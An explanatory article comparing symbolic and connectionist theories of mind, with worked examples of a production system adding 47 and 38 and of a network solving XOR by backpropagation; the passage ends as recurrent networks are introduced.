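# Symbolic and connectionist accounts of mind

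## The two accounts of mind and the question between them

The symbolic and connectionist accounts of mind are two theories of how people think, perceive and remember. According to the symbolic account, which philosophers also call the classical account, thinking is manipulating structured symbols by rules, much as a computer runs a program. According to the connectionist account, thinking is the spread of activation through a large network of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. Both have roots in the 1940s, and psychologists, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued over them since the 1980s.

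Both theories have to explain how people understand the sentence "John loves Mary". A listener who understands it knows who loves whom. The same listener has no trouble with "Mary loves John", which has the same words but a different meaning.

Classical theorists suppose that the listener's mind contains something like words. Three mental symbols, JOHN, LOVES and MARY, combine into a mental sentence, JOHN LOVES MARY, whose meaning depends on the meanings of the parts and on their order. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived this old idea in 1975 and called the medium a language of thought. Rules then act on the form of the sentence. A rule that turns any expression of the form X LOVES Y into SOMEBODY LOVES Y will work on John and Mary, and on any other pair, without further learning. The mind can also represent "Mary loves John" with the same symbols by swapping JOHN and MARY.

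Connectionists start from a network of units, each with a numerical level of activation, joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. The words of the sentence activate some units, these excite or inhibit others, and the network reaches a pattern of activation that represents John loving Mary. The listener's knowledge of English lies in the weights, which experience has adjusted. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton stressed in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that such a process can weigh many cues at once. The grammar of "I saw the sheep grazing in the field" allows the speaker to be the one grazing, but readers take it to be the sheep, because they use meaning to work out the grammar as well as grammar to work out the meaning. The pattern also does not need a separate part for each word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*,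 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how to encode "John loves Mary" without explicitly representing its parts, while keeping the information about them recoverable.

The classical account can explain the relation between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" with little extra work, but the sheep example takes more. For connectionist accounts, roughly the reverse is true.

### Representation, computation and architecture

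A representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as an object, a property, a word or an event. A mental word JOHN would be a representation, and so would a pattern of activation that occurs when a person thinks of John. Some philosophers and psychologists, including behaviourists, have held that a science of mind can do without such states, but most connectionists disagree. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known attack on connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that symbolic and connectionist theorists both accept representations. Connectionist modellers label their units, or groups of units, with what they stand for. Even Smolensky's "subsymbolic" states, which are finer-grained than the concepts we can name, have meanings; in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase, subsymbolic theories just "slice them thinner".

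Both accounts also hold that the mind computes. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the classical idea of computation its exact form in 1936. He imagined a machine that scans a tape one cell at a time. A finite table determines what it does next (write a symbol, erase one, move along the tape) from the symbol in the cell and the machine's current state. Turing argued that such a machine can replicate any step-by-step procedure that a person could carry out on symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, classical theorists claim that reasoning, deciding and problem solving literally are computations of this general kind, but they need not claim that the mind is a programmable computer. They do not believe that there is a tape in the head. Networks compute differently, with each unit multiplying its inputs by their weights, adding up the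 results, and turning the total into an activation. Most connectionists could accept Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* cites.

The two accounts differ over the mind's cognitive architecture, meaning its fixed basic operations and stores, as distinct from what it knows. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this architecture to the contents of a computer's "user's manual". Learning chess gives a person new knowledge but does not change the architecture, which includes how memory retrieves an item and what kinds of structure the mind can build.

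The two accounts differ even on a simple inference, such as the step from "A and B" to "A". In Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine, the expression "A&B" is written on a tape and physically contains the expression "A". A rule that applies to anything of the form P&Q writes down P, however long and complicated P and Q are. In their connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and exciting the first excites the second. The first node has no parts corresponding to the "A" and "B" in its label. Exciting it leads to the right conclusion because somebody wired that connection or because training produced it.

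From this contrast, Fodor and Pylyshyn drew two claims that define a classical model. Its representations have a combinatorial structure, in which complex symbols contain simpler ones and take their meaning from them. Its processes are sensitive to that structure, so the form of a representation causes what happens next. This definition leaves out much that people associate with computers. A classical mind may carry out many operations at once, and it need not have a central executive or contain explicit statements of the rules its behaviour follows. Objections to serial processing or central control therefore don't count against the theory. Their picture of connectionism is also a simplification, and they admitted that some connectionists in good standing might not endorse it. Codes like Smolensky's, whose parts can be recovered although none appears explicitly, fit neither of the two machines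 neatly.

### Marr's three levels

Much of this argument uses vocabulary from the vision scientist David Marr. In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio argued that one can analyse neural systems at several levels. In his book *Vision* (1982), Marr refined the idea into three levels and extended it to any information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system computes it, including the representations it uses and the procedure that operates on them. The implementational level covers the physical medium, such as neurons or silicon.

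A description at one level is compatible with several at the level below. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with the choice of a breakfast cereal. Suppose a shopper's mind computes which option has the highest expected value. It might calculate every value and compare them, choose the option whose most likely outcome has the best payoff, or imagine a few outcomes for each option and average their payoffs. Either neurons or silicon could carry out any of these procedures.

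For "John loves Mary", the computational description is a mapping from a string of words to a state of affairs with a lover and a beloved. Symbolists and connectionists can both accept that description, and both accept that neurons carry it out. They disagree about whether, at the level in between, the mind gets from the words to the meaning by building and transforming a symbol structure or by settling into a pattern of activation.

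Connectionists have treated the two accounts as rival psychological theories, but some critics have disagreed. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Donald Broadbent conceded that memories are probably distributed over many units, but argued that this was a fact about implementation, on which psychological evidence had no bearing. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, answered that their model belonged to the algorithmic level and so competed directly with other psychological theories. Three years later Fodor and Pylyshyn took a position close to Broadbent's, concluding that the standard arguments for connectionism are coherent only if networks are an account of how the brain implements a classical mind.

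Marr's scheme does not settle this dispute, partly because networks fit it badly. Saying that each unit sums its weighted inputs describes both a procedure and, in idealised form, the tissue. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. It also notes that Allen Newell and John Anderson, who both built symbolic models of the mind, wanted to divide Marr's middle level into the algorithm and the cognitive architecture that runs it. This division helps because two people adding numbers can use different algorithms, one counting on and the other recalling the sum, on what is presumably the same architecture.

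### From 1943 to language models

Both traditions trace back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They described idealised neurons that are either on or off, and studied networks in which these neurons act as logic gates. They were the first to suggest that something like a Turing machine might be a good model of the mind. Their paper also started neural network research and influenced the design of the digital computer.

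Symbolic programs had the first successes. In 1956 Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was simpler than theirs. Newell and Simon then modelled human problem solvers in the same style, and in 1976 they generalised the approach into the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence requires symbol manipulation.

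Early interest in networks, meanwhile, was brief. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting its weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that the simplest networks of this type cannot compute certain elementary functions, such as "one or the other but not both". The book helped turn funders away from networks. Through the 1970s most cognitive scientists worked with symbols, and in 1975 Fodor called the classical approach "the only game in town".

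In 1986, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Their networks had intermediate layers of units, so Minsky and Papert's proof did not apply to them, and could be trained with a procedure called backpropagation. Connectionists were soon modelling speech perception, sentence comprehension and the way children learn verbs. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical account, arguing that a network must implement a symbol system to guarantee that a mind able to understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

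Networks returned to the centre of artificial intelligence in 2012, when a many-layered network called AlexNet far outdid earlier programs at classifying images. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, followed in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The old arguments about networks returned too. In *Looking back, looking ahead* (2021), Goel, who had been a doctoral student when the 1986 volumes appeared, heard the same claims from connectionists and the same doubts from their critics. Goel thought the idea that networks would manage common-sense and causal reasoning without built-in symbols was still mostly a promise. That judgement quickly became dated, and the evidence has changed much more than the arguments have.

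### Three questions that people run together

The debate has lasted so long partly because its participants often answer different questions. One is whether the brain is a network, which nobody denies. Artificial networks resemble it only crudely. Real neurons are far more varied than the units in a typical model, most of them signal in discrete spikes, and a synapse cannot switch between exciting and inhibiting as a trained weight can. But even a perfect model of the brain's network would not settle whether thought is symbolic. A digital computer is a network of logic gates that runs symbolic programs, and neurons could be related to thought in the same way. Conversely, researchers routinely simulate neural networks on digital computers, and this does not make the networks symbolic theories of mind.

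A different question is whether networks can behave as if they followed rules. In one sense they clearly can, because an engineer can wire simple threshold units into any computing machine, short of unlimited memory. The more interesting question is whether networks can learn to do so. McClelland and colleagues wanted learning to yield connection strengths that let a network act "as though it knew the rules", with no rule written anywhere. There was little evidence on this in 1988, but there is a great deal now. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and that the novel text language models produce is generally grammatical. They also report that a misspelling or a change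 of capitalisation can alter what a language model does, unlike a system that followed rules strictly. But people also depart from rules, and both people and language models let what they know about the world distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid.

Neither of these answers settles whether the best psychological explanation uses symbols, which is the main disagreement between the two camps. Eliminative connectionists, as the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince named them in 1988, expect networks to replace symbolic models. Implementationists expect networks to explain how the brain runs a symbolic process that is real in its own right. Many connectionists hold a view between these two. McClelland and colleagues treat the symbols and rules of the older theories as approximate descriptions of what emerges when many units interact, and they consider these descriptions often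 good enough to use but sometimes wrong.

Rule-like behaviour in networks can be read in two opposite ways, so it does not decide among these positions. Griffiths and colleagues use it to challenge the old inference that people's minds must work on symbols because people can combine ideas and produce novelty. That inference fails if a system with no built-in symbols can do much the same. They would keep symbolic theories at Marr's computational level, to describe the problems that minds have to solve, and use networks to explain how minds solve them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suspect instead that training has put symbols into the networks. They closely approximated the internal activation patterns of seven language models with an equation that pairs each item with its position in a structure. When they edited one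 model's internal state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, the model continued as if the lawyer were the clever one.

That experiment comes close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn required, because it shows that the structure affects behaviour. But it concerns how language models encode their input, and it leaves open whether later processing applies rules to the form of those encodings. It is also not evidence about people, whose internal states nobody can edit so precisely. To study people, Griffiths and colleagues want tasks unlike anything in a language model's training data, on which researchers can compare the errors, hesitations and reported reasons of humans and networks, as well as their scores.

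## How a symbol system works

The classical account needs to explain what a symbol is without assuming a mind that can already read it. Newell and Simon published such an explanation in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* in 1976. They described a kind of machine called a physical symbol system and claimed that people are physical symbol systems.

A symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns such as ink marks, voltages in a computer's memory or, if the symbolic account of mind is right, states of the brain. Symbols combine into expressions, in which they stand in some physical relation to one another, such as being side by side. The numerals 47 and 74 are different expressions containing the same two symbols, 4 and 7. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so its stock of expressions changes as it runs.

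Newell and Simon used two definitions to connect expressions to other things. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A file name designates a file because a computer that has the name can open or erase the file. The system can interpret an expression, such as a line of a computer program, if it designates a process that the system can carry out. Interpretation allows a machine to keep its instructions in the same form as its data, and so to copy and rewrite them.

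Newell and Simon added five further requirements. Symbols must be arbitrary, so that any symbol may designate any expression. Nothing about the shape 7, for example, suits it to stand for seven. But what a complex expression designates depends on its symbols and their arrangement. The machine must also have an expression that designates each process it can perform. It must be able to create any expression and modify it in any way. Expressions must last until some process changes or deletes them. Finally, the machine must be able to hold an essentially unbounded number of expressions. General-purpose computers come close to meeting all five requirements, but people fit them less obviously because they forget things without meaning to.

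The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action, meaning that in any real situation the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

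Newell and Simon regarded this as an empirical claim that could be false, like the germ theory of disease. As evidence for sufficiency, they cited programs that played chess and handled natural language, and for necessity, symbolic models of human problem solving. They also pointed to the lack of competing explanations, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology, which explained thought and perception by organised wholes, had shown how its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

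The argument from lack of competition no longer works, because trained networks are now a specific and successful competitor. The necessity claim could still be true if the networks turn out to contain symbol structures, as McCoy and colleagues suspect. The sufficiency claim is safer but less informative than it seems, because a physical symbol system is a universal computer and can simulate any network. If some network can be intelligent, a symbol system that simulates it can be too, but its symbols might stand for weights and activations instead of John and Mary.

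### Production systems

The definition does not specify how a mind organises its processes. In 1973 Newell proposed that it uses a production system, and psychologists have built many models of this type since. Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances*, explain the design with the example of someone shouting "Fire!". A person reading in a library looks up to find the source of the shout, while a police officer training on a firing range pulls the trigger. Each follows a rule, called a production, with an "if" part (the condition) and a "then" part (the action). Productions are the system's long-term knowledge of how to do things. Working memory contains expressions that describe the current situation and goals, such as being on a firing range or wanting to leave the room.

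The system repeats a three-step cycle. It matches the conditions of all its rules against working memory at once, selects one of the matching rules, and carries out that rule's action, which may move the body or change working memory. The next cycle begins from the changed memory. Choosing among several matching rules is called conflict resolution. Some systems choose the rule that refers to the newest items in memory or has the most conditions. Others choose rules that have worked well in the past.

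Control is central because all the rules read and write the same memory and a single selection step determines what happens next. But no master program lists the steps in order. LibreTexts' *A Classical Architecture for Cognition* compares this to insects building a nest, where each addition prompts the next without any insect giving orders, though it adds that production systems usually do not work purely in this way. Control is also serial, because the system compares all the rules with memory at once but acts on only one. Newell and Simon justified this by arguing that a system that can do only a little processing in any short interval might as well do one thing at a time. Some designs let every matching rule act, but Schunn and Klahr point out that this only postpones the choice, since the body eventually has to do one thing or another.

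### Adding 47 and 38

Five rules are enough to add a pair of two-digit numbers such as 47 and 38. The rules work on one column at a time, starting with the ones and moving left.

- ADD: if the current column holds the digits x and y and has no sum yet, and x + y = s is a known fact, then record s as the column's sum.
- SPLIT: if the current column has a sum, and the sum has two digits, 1 and r, then keep r as the sum and leave a carry for the next column.
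- CARRY: if the current column has a sum, and a carry is waiting for that column, then replace the sum with the next number up and delete the carry.
- WRITE: if the current column has a sum, then move the sum to the answer and make the next column the current one.
- STOP: if the current column holds no digits, then stop.

The letters are variables, so ADD applies to any two digits. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial*, a manual for a widely used production system, contains a similar rule. The system looks up facts such as 7 + 8 = 15 in a long-term store, although some designs keep arithmetic facts among the rules. When several rules match, the system applies the one with the most conditions.

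At the start, working memory contains the digits in their columns and a note that the ones column is current. The digits stay there throughout, so the table leaves them out.

| Cycle | Working memory | Rules that match | Rule that fires, and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current column: ones | ADD | ADD records 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 |
| 2 | Current column: ones; sum: 15 | SPLIT, WRITE | SPLIT keeps 5 and leaves a carry for the tens |
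| 3 | Current column: ones; sum: 5; carry for the tens | WRITE | WRITE moves 5 to the answer and turns to the tens |
| 4 | Current column: tens; carry for the tens; answer: 5 | ADD | ADD records 7 as the sum of 4 and 3 |
| 5 | Current column: tens; sum: 7; carry for the tens; answer: 5 | CARRY, WRITE | CARRY changes 7 to 8 and deletes the carry |
| 6 | Current column: tens; sum: 8; answer: 5 | WRITE | WRITE moves 8 to the answer and turns to the hundreds |
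| 7 | Current column: hundreds; answer: 85 | STOP | STOP ends the process |

Conflict resolution matters in cycles 2 and 5. If the system had chosen WRITE in cycle 2, it would have written 15 in the answer and then 7 to its left, producing 715.

One working model of this kind is Soar, a production system that Newell helped to develop. It has a demonstration project that solves random three-column addition and subtraction problems. Such models can also predict how long people take. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) measured how long college students looked at each symbol in equations such as x + 4 + 3 = 13. In his model, reading a symbol takes about 300 milliseconds and each rule that fires adds about 100. Students spent about 400 milliseconds on each of the first three symbols, where the model fires one rule. They spent about 550 on the 3, where it fires two rules and retrieves the fact that 4 +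 3 = 7. The fit is good, but the modeller decides how finely to divide the work into rules, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

### The language of thought

The addition rules operate only on the form of numerals. SPLIT, for example, applies to any two-digit numeral, and it would do the same if numerals meant nothing. The system still adds correctly because the form of a numeral corresponds to the number it stands for. In 15, the 1 stands for ten, and carrying it to the next column preserves that value.

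Fodor's language of thought hypothesis extends this principle to thinking in general. He argued that the mind computes, and that computing requires a system of representations. Rules that depend only on the form of these representations can still preserve truth. For example, a rule can derive "A" from "A and B" by form alone, and "A" is true whenever "A and B" is true. So a mechanical process can reason sensibly without an inner reader who understands the symbols.

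Fodor and Pylyshyn took the idea of mental symbols with parts literally. They held that if one symbol is part of another, some physical relation between brain states must correspond to that relation, and that these physical facts must be what causes behaviour. Two expressions with the same meaning can therefore have different effects. For example, XLVII stands for the same number as 47, but the five addition rules cannot use it.

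Having structure is not enough to make a representation language-like, since maps and pictures have structure too. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, therefore identify a language of thought by six more specific properties:

- Discrete constituents: one can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
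- Role-filler independence: JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate–argument structure: a predicate such as "is tall" applies to an argument such as "Mary" to form something that can be true or false.
- Logical operators: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and each works in the same way whatever it applies to.
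- Inferential promiscuity: the mind can use the representations in reasoning automatically, without putting them into English or any other natural language.
- Abstract conceptual content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

A system need not have all six properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties tend to occur together, and argue that this happens in vision, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in adults' quick intuitive judgements. They treat systematicity as evidence for a language of thought, not as part of its definition.

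Some of the evidence that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite comes from experiments on learning new concepts. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) taught people invented words by example. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. They then compared people's learning with that of computer models. Models that had only simple features, or that judged by similarity to remembered examples, matched people poorly. Models with the full set of logical operators did better, and adding quantifiers such as "all" and "some" improved the match again. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that a model's success does not prove that the mind uses the same format, and they rely mainly on other experiments.

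Lupyan (2023) objected in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that people perform much worse than creatures with built-in logic should. Children under about five have great trouble learning categories defined by even simple rules, and adults find rules of the form "one or the other but not both" difficult. In one non-linguistic task, about 40% of participants failed to discover that the categories depended on who was acting and who was acted upon. Those who did were better at classifying new cases that resembled a typical actor. Lupyan also noted that illiterate children, unlike literate ones, cannot count the words in a spoken sentence.

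Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that many failures of reasoning come from how the mind stores and uses beliefs, not from their format, and that mental operators need not exactly match those in logic textbooks. The point about counting words seems weak, because people routinely follow grammatical rules that they cannot state. The finding about typical actors is harder to answer, because if the role of actor is independent of whoever fills it, something else has to explain why typical actors are easier to recognise.

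The philosopher David Chalmers raised a different objection in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. He accepted that people have structured representations, in which BIDEN and PRESIDENT combine to form BIDEN IS PRESIDENT and can recombine in other thoughts. But Fodor had also claimed that the mind computes over these symbols, so that the smallest units of meaning are also the smallest units of computation. Most connectionists reject this second claim, because most networks compute over units that may have no meaning individually. Chalmers argued that the six properties establish the weaker claim, that people have structured representations, but do not support the stronger one.

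Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answered that combining symbols is itself a computation, and that their evidence concerns how people use structured thoughts in reasoning as well as how they store them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the structure plays no part in thinking, but it does not meet Chalmers's main point, because they allow that subsymbolic processes might carry out the computation. They also say they do not know whether the six properties define a language of thought or are only symptoms of a deeper mechanism. If they are symptoms, a network might show all six without having the mechanism.

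### Meaning, learning and brittleness

Even supporters of the classical account usually admit that it has trouble explaining how its basic symbols get their meanings. The best-known version of the problem is Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook that says which shapes to write in response to others. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. In 1990 Stevan Harnad named the difficulty the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The addition system has the same problem, because it connects the numeral 7 to other numerals but not to any group of seven things.

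Newell and Simon explained the link between a symbol and a thing as designation, meaning that the symbol lets a system find or act on the thing. Anderson's theory describes how perception could set up such links. Simple features, such as the bars of a letter H, are available across the whole visual field. When the system attends to them, it recognises the pattern and creates a symbol structure for the letter, which its rules can then use. This ties the symbol to something outside the system, but the theory assumes the features without explaining them.

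Such a link may also not be enough to fix a meaning. Hartshorne and colleagues agree that the mind has language-like representations, but want to tie concepts such as CAT to the procedures by which people recognise cats. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that concepts are tied to such procedures but deny that this tie is what gives them their meaning. They point out that if Alice beats Bart at tug-of-war in thick fog, it is true that she beat him even if nobody could recognise the event. They suspect that basic concepts have no internal parts, but leave open what a concept such as BOTTLE refers to when someone drinks the bottle and then smashes it.

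Researchers also disagree about where the symbols come from. Fodor thought the basic ones were innate. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make no such claim, and the psychologist Fei Xu has suggested that learning words may give infants a language of thought. At 10 months, infants who see a duck and a ball emerge one after the other from behind a screen do not use the difference in kind to work out that there are two objects. By 12 months they do, and by then they have heard many words for kinds of objects. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the younger infants may have the information but fail to use it. They cite an experiment in which 12-month-olds learned categories without labels, and the infants' brain responses then distinguished between the categories. But 12-month-olds have already heard a great deal of speech, so the experiment does not rule out Xu's suggestion.

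Most production systems of the early 1970s could not learn, and their designers wrote the rules by hand, expecting to add learning later. According to Schunn and Klahr, when modellers added learning in the 1980s, some models stopped working, and many of the handwritten rules were ones the learning mechanisms could not have produced.

Later systems form new rules from successful experience. Once a Soar system has found by trial and error which key opens a door, it forms a rule that picks the right key directly from the look of the key and the door. Anderson's system learns from worked examples. Given 3x + 7 = 13 followed by 3x = 6, it matches the 3x in the two lines, finds the fact that 7 + 6 = 13, and forms a general rule for solving such equations. Anderson estimates that mathematical competence requires thousands of rules and language tens of thousands, which people have to learn more or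 less one by one. These mechanisms explain how a learner builds on existing knowledge, but the theory assumes that the ability to notice the right correspondence between two examples is part of the architecture.

Even a large set of rules leaves gaps. When the system uses the five addition rules to add 67 + 58, it carries a 1 into the hundreds column, which has no digits, and stops with the answer 25. If STOP also required that no carry be waiting, no rule would match and the system would halt without an answer. Critics call such failures brittleness. A sixth rule can fill the gap: if the current column has no digits and a carry is waiting, write 1 and stop. The system chooses this rule over STOP because it has more conditions, and the answer is 125.

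Adding rules to fill gaps works surprisingly well. TacAir-Soar, with tens of thousands of rules, could fly a simulated fighter in real time and give a spoken summary of the mission afterward. But somebody has to foresee each gap or learn from it, and the rules interfere with one another. A new rule that changes a goal halfway through a procedure can disrupt the steps that follow.

Defenders of the classical account reply that people are brittle too. Goldwater, in *Cognitive Modeling*, describes how Richard Young and Tim O'Shea reproduced children's subtraction mistakes by removing rules from a correct set, which suggests that some errors are what a missing rule would produce. Defenders also reply that a system with no suitable rule can fall back on general methods, such as searching through possible steps. Another reply is to make the choice of rules and facts a matter of degree. In Anderson's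 theory, every fact has a level of activation that reflects how useful it has been in the past and how well it fits the present context, so the system can respond sensibly to situations its designers did not foresee. This adds to a symbol system the kind of graded activation that connectionist networks are built from.

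## How a connectionist network works

A connectionist network's weights determine what it does with any input. The network has no written facts or rules to choose between, whereas in Anderson's theory activation helps a symbol system choose which stored fact or rule to use. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) compares the weights to a conventional computer's program, except that many networks program themselves by learning.

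### Units and weights

A network has input units, whose activations come from outside, and output units, whose activations are its answer. Most networks also have hidden units in between. Every unit that receives connections does the same two things. It first computes its net input, by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection and adding up the products:

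net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the activation of the first sending unit, w₁ is the weight of the connection from it, and so on. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it.

The unit then turns its net input into an activation. The simplest method is a threshold: the activation is 1 if the net input exceeds some fixed number, and 0 otherwise. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, mostly used a smooth alternative, the logistic function:

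a = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

The logistic function rises gradually from near 0 to near 1 as a unit's net input increases. A net input of −2 gives an activation of 0.12, a net input of 0 gives 0.5, and a net input of 2 gives 0.88. Modellers usually add a constant, called the bias, to each unit's net input, which has the same effect as a threshold.

Without this second step, units would pass on their net inputs unchanged. Each added layer would then compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums of the original inputs, so a single layer of connections could compute the same outputs.

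### Why some problems need hidden units

Minsky and Papert's best-known example of a problem that the simplest networks cannot solve is XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Suppose the two inputs connect directly to one threshold unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. When both inputs are 0, the net input is 0 and the unit must stay off, so θ cannot be negative. Either input alone must turn the unit on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ. But that sum is the net input when both inputs are 1, so any weights that work in the first three cases turn the unit on in the fourth, when it should stay off.

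Two hidden units solve the problem. Both receive the two inputs with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it computes OR: it comes on if at least one input is on. The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND: it comes on only if both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the OR unit's activation with a weight of 1 and the AND unit's with a weight of −2.

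| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Net input to the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

Rumelhart and colleagues explained that XOR is difficult for a network without hidden units because such a network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, while XOR requires the same output for 0, 0 and 1, 1, which have nothing in common. Hidden units recode the inputs. In the table, 0, 1 and 1, 0 are different inputs but produce the same pattern in the hidden units, so the output unit can treat them as one case.

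Minsky and Papert knew that a network with enough hidden units could compute any such mapping, but nobody had a dependable way to find the right weights except by working them out by hand.

### Learning from errors

For a network without hidden units, a simple rule does the job. After each example, it changes every weight by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

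If a unit has weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 and passes on its net input unchanged, the inputs 1, 0 and 1 give an output of 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the target is 1, the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first and third weights each grow by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. The second stays the same because its input was 0, so it did not contribute to the error. The weights are now 0.36, 0.5 and 0.16, and the same inputs give an output of 0.52. Each further update removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten updates the output is about 0.94.

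Training examples give target values for a network's output units but not for its hidden units. Backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues described, calculates an error for each hidden unit from the errors of the units it sends output to.

Suppose the XOR network, partway through training, gives too high an output for the inputs 1, 1. The AND unit inhibits the output unit, so making the AND unit more active would reduce the error. The procedure therefore raises the weights from the inputs to the AND unit. The OR unit excites the output unit, so the procedure lowers the weights from the inputs to the OR unit. It also adjusts the connections from both hidden units to the output. In a larger network, a hidden unit may affect many others. To find its error, the procedure multiplies each of their errors by the weight of the connecting link, adds the results, and scales the sum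 by how sensitive the hidden unit's activation is to a small change in its net input. The calculation works backwards one layer at a time.

The learning procedure needs units with a smooth activation function. A small change in net input usually makes no difference to a threshold unit's output, so the procedure could not determine which way to adjust the weights. The logistic function is steepest when the activation is 0.5, so weights change most for units that are not yet clearly on or off. Modellers start with small random weights because, if all the weights were equal, every hidden unit would receive the same error and the units would remain identical.

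The procedure could in principle settle on a set of weights that no small change improves but that still gives wrong answers. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and this happened only twice. One successful network, with a single hidden unit and direct connections from input to output, needed 558 passes through the four examples. Its hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, and then suppressed the output. A designer would probably have made the hidden unit come on only when both inputs were on.

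### Distributed representation and emergence

Hidden units often represent inputs jointly, so no single unit can be given a simple label. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with eight input units, eight output units and only three hidden units. It had to turn on the output unit in the same position as the active input unit, which meant encoding eight items in three hidden units. The third item produced the hidden activations 1, 1, 0, the fourth 1, 1, 1, and the fifth 0, 1, 1.

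This is a distributed representation. The first hidden unit, for example, is fully on for the third, fourth and seventh items, and no hidden unit stands for the fourth item alone. A local representation, with one unit for each item, would need eight hidden units. Distributed representations also help a network generalise, because a new pattern that overlaps with familiar ones produces a similar response. They can help it recall a whole memory from a fragment. A drawback is interference, because changing a weight to improve the response to one item also affects the other items that use it.

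Connectionists say that rule-like behaviour emerges in such networks, meaning that the network as a whole behaves as a rule describes, although it contains no statement of the rule and no part of it controls the rest. The XOR network's output always fits the rule "one or the other but not both", yet each unit only adds up its own inputs, and none checks the result against the rule. Similarly, a planet's orbit fits a law of motion although the planet contains no statement of that law.

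A network can produce behaviour in the right order without a controller that steps through a list. Rumelhart built a model of skilled typing with the psychologist Donald Norman in which a unit for the word "very" excites a unit for each of its letters, and each letter unit inhibits those for the letters after it. The V unit is therefore the most active, and the model types V first. The keystroke shuts off the V unit, which frees the E unit to become the most active. While the model types V, the E and R units are already pulling the hand towards the upper row, much as real typists' hands prepare for letters to come.

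According to Smolensky, a network's behaviour sometimes departs from the rule that describes it, because other connections can outweigh the influence of any one connection.

A mind without stored rules can still be classical by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, since a symbol machine's program can be entirely in its wiring. But the machine must explicitly represent the expressions it works on. In the addition system, for instance, even if the five rules were part of the hardware, working memory would still have to contain the digits and the carry. So it is more informative to ask whether a network's internal states have parts that its later processing uses. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that connectionists would have a problem if people were found to follow explicitly represented rules.

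### Recurrent networks and transformers

In the networks described so far, activation flows in one direction, from input to output. These networks are called feedforward, and unless their weights change, they give the same response to an input whatever came before it. But to understand a sentence, a listener has to remember the earlier words.

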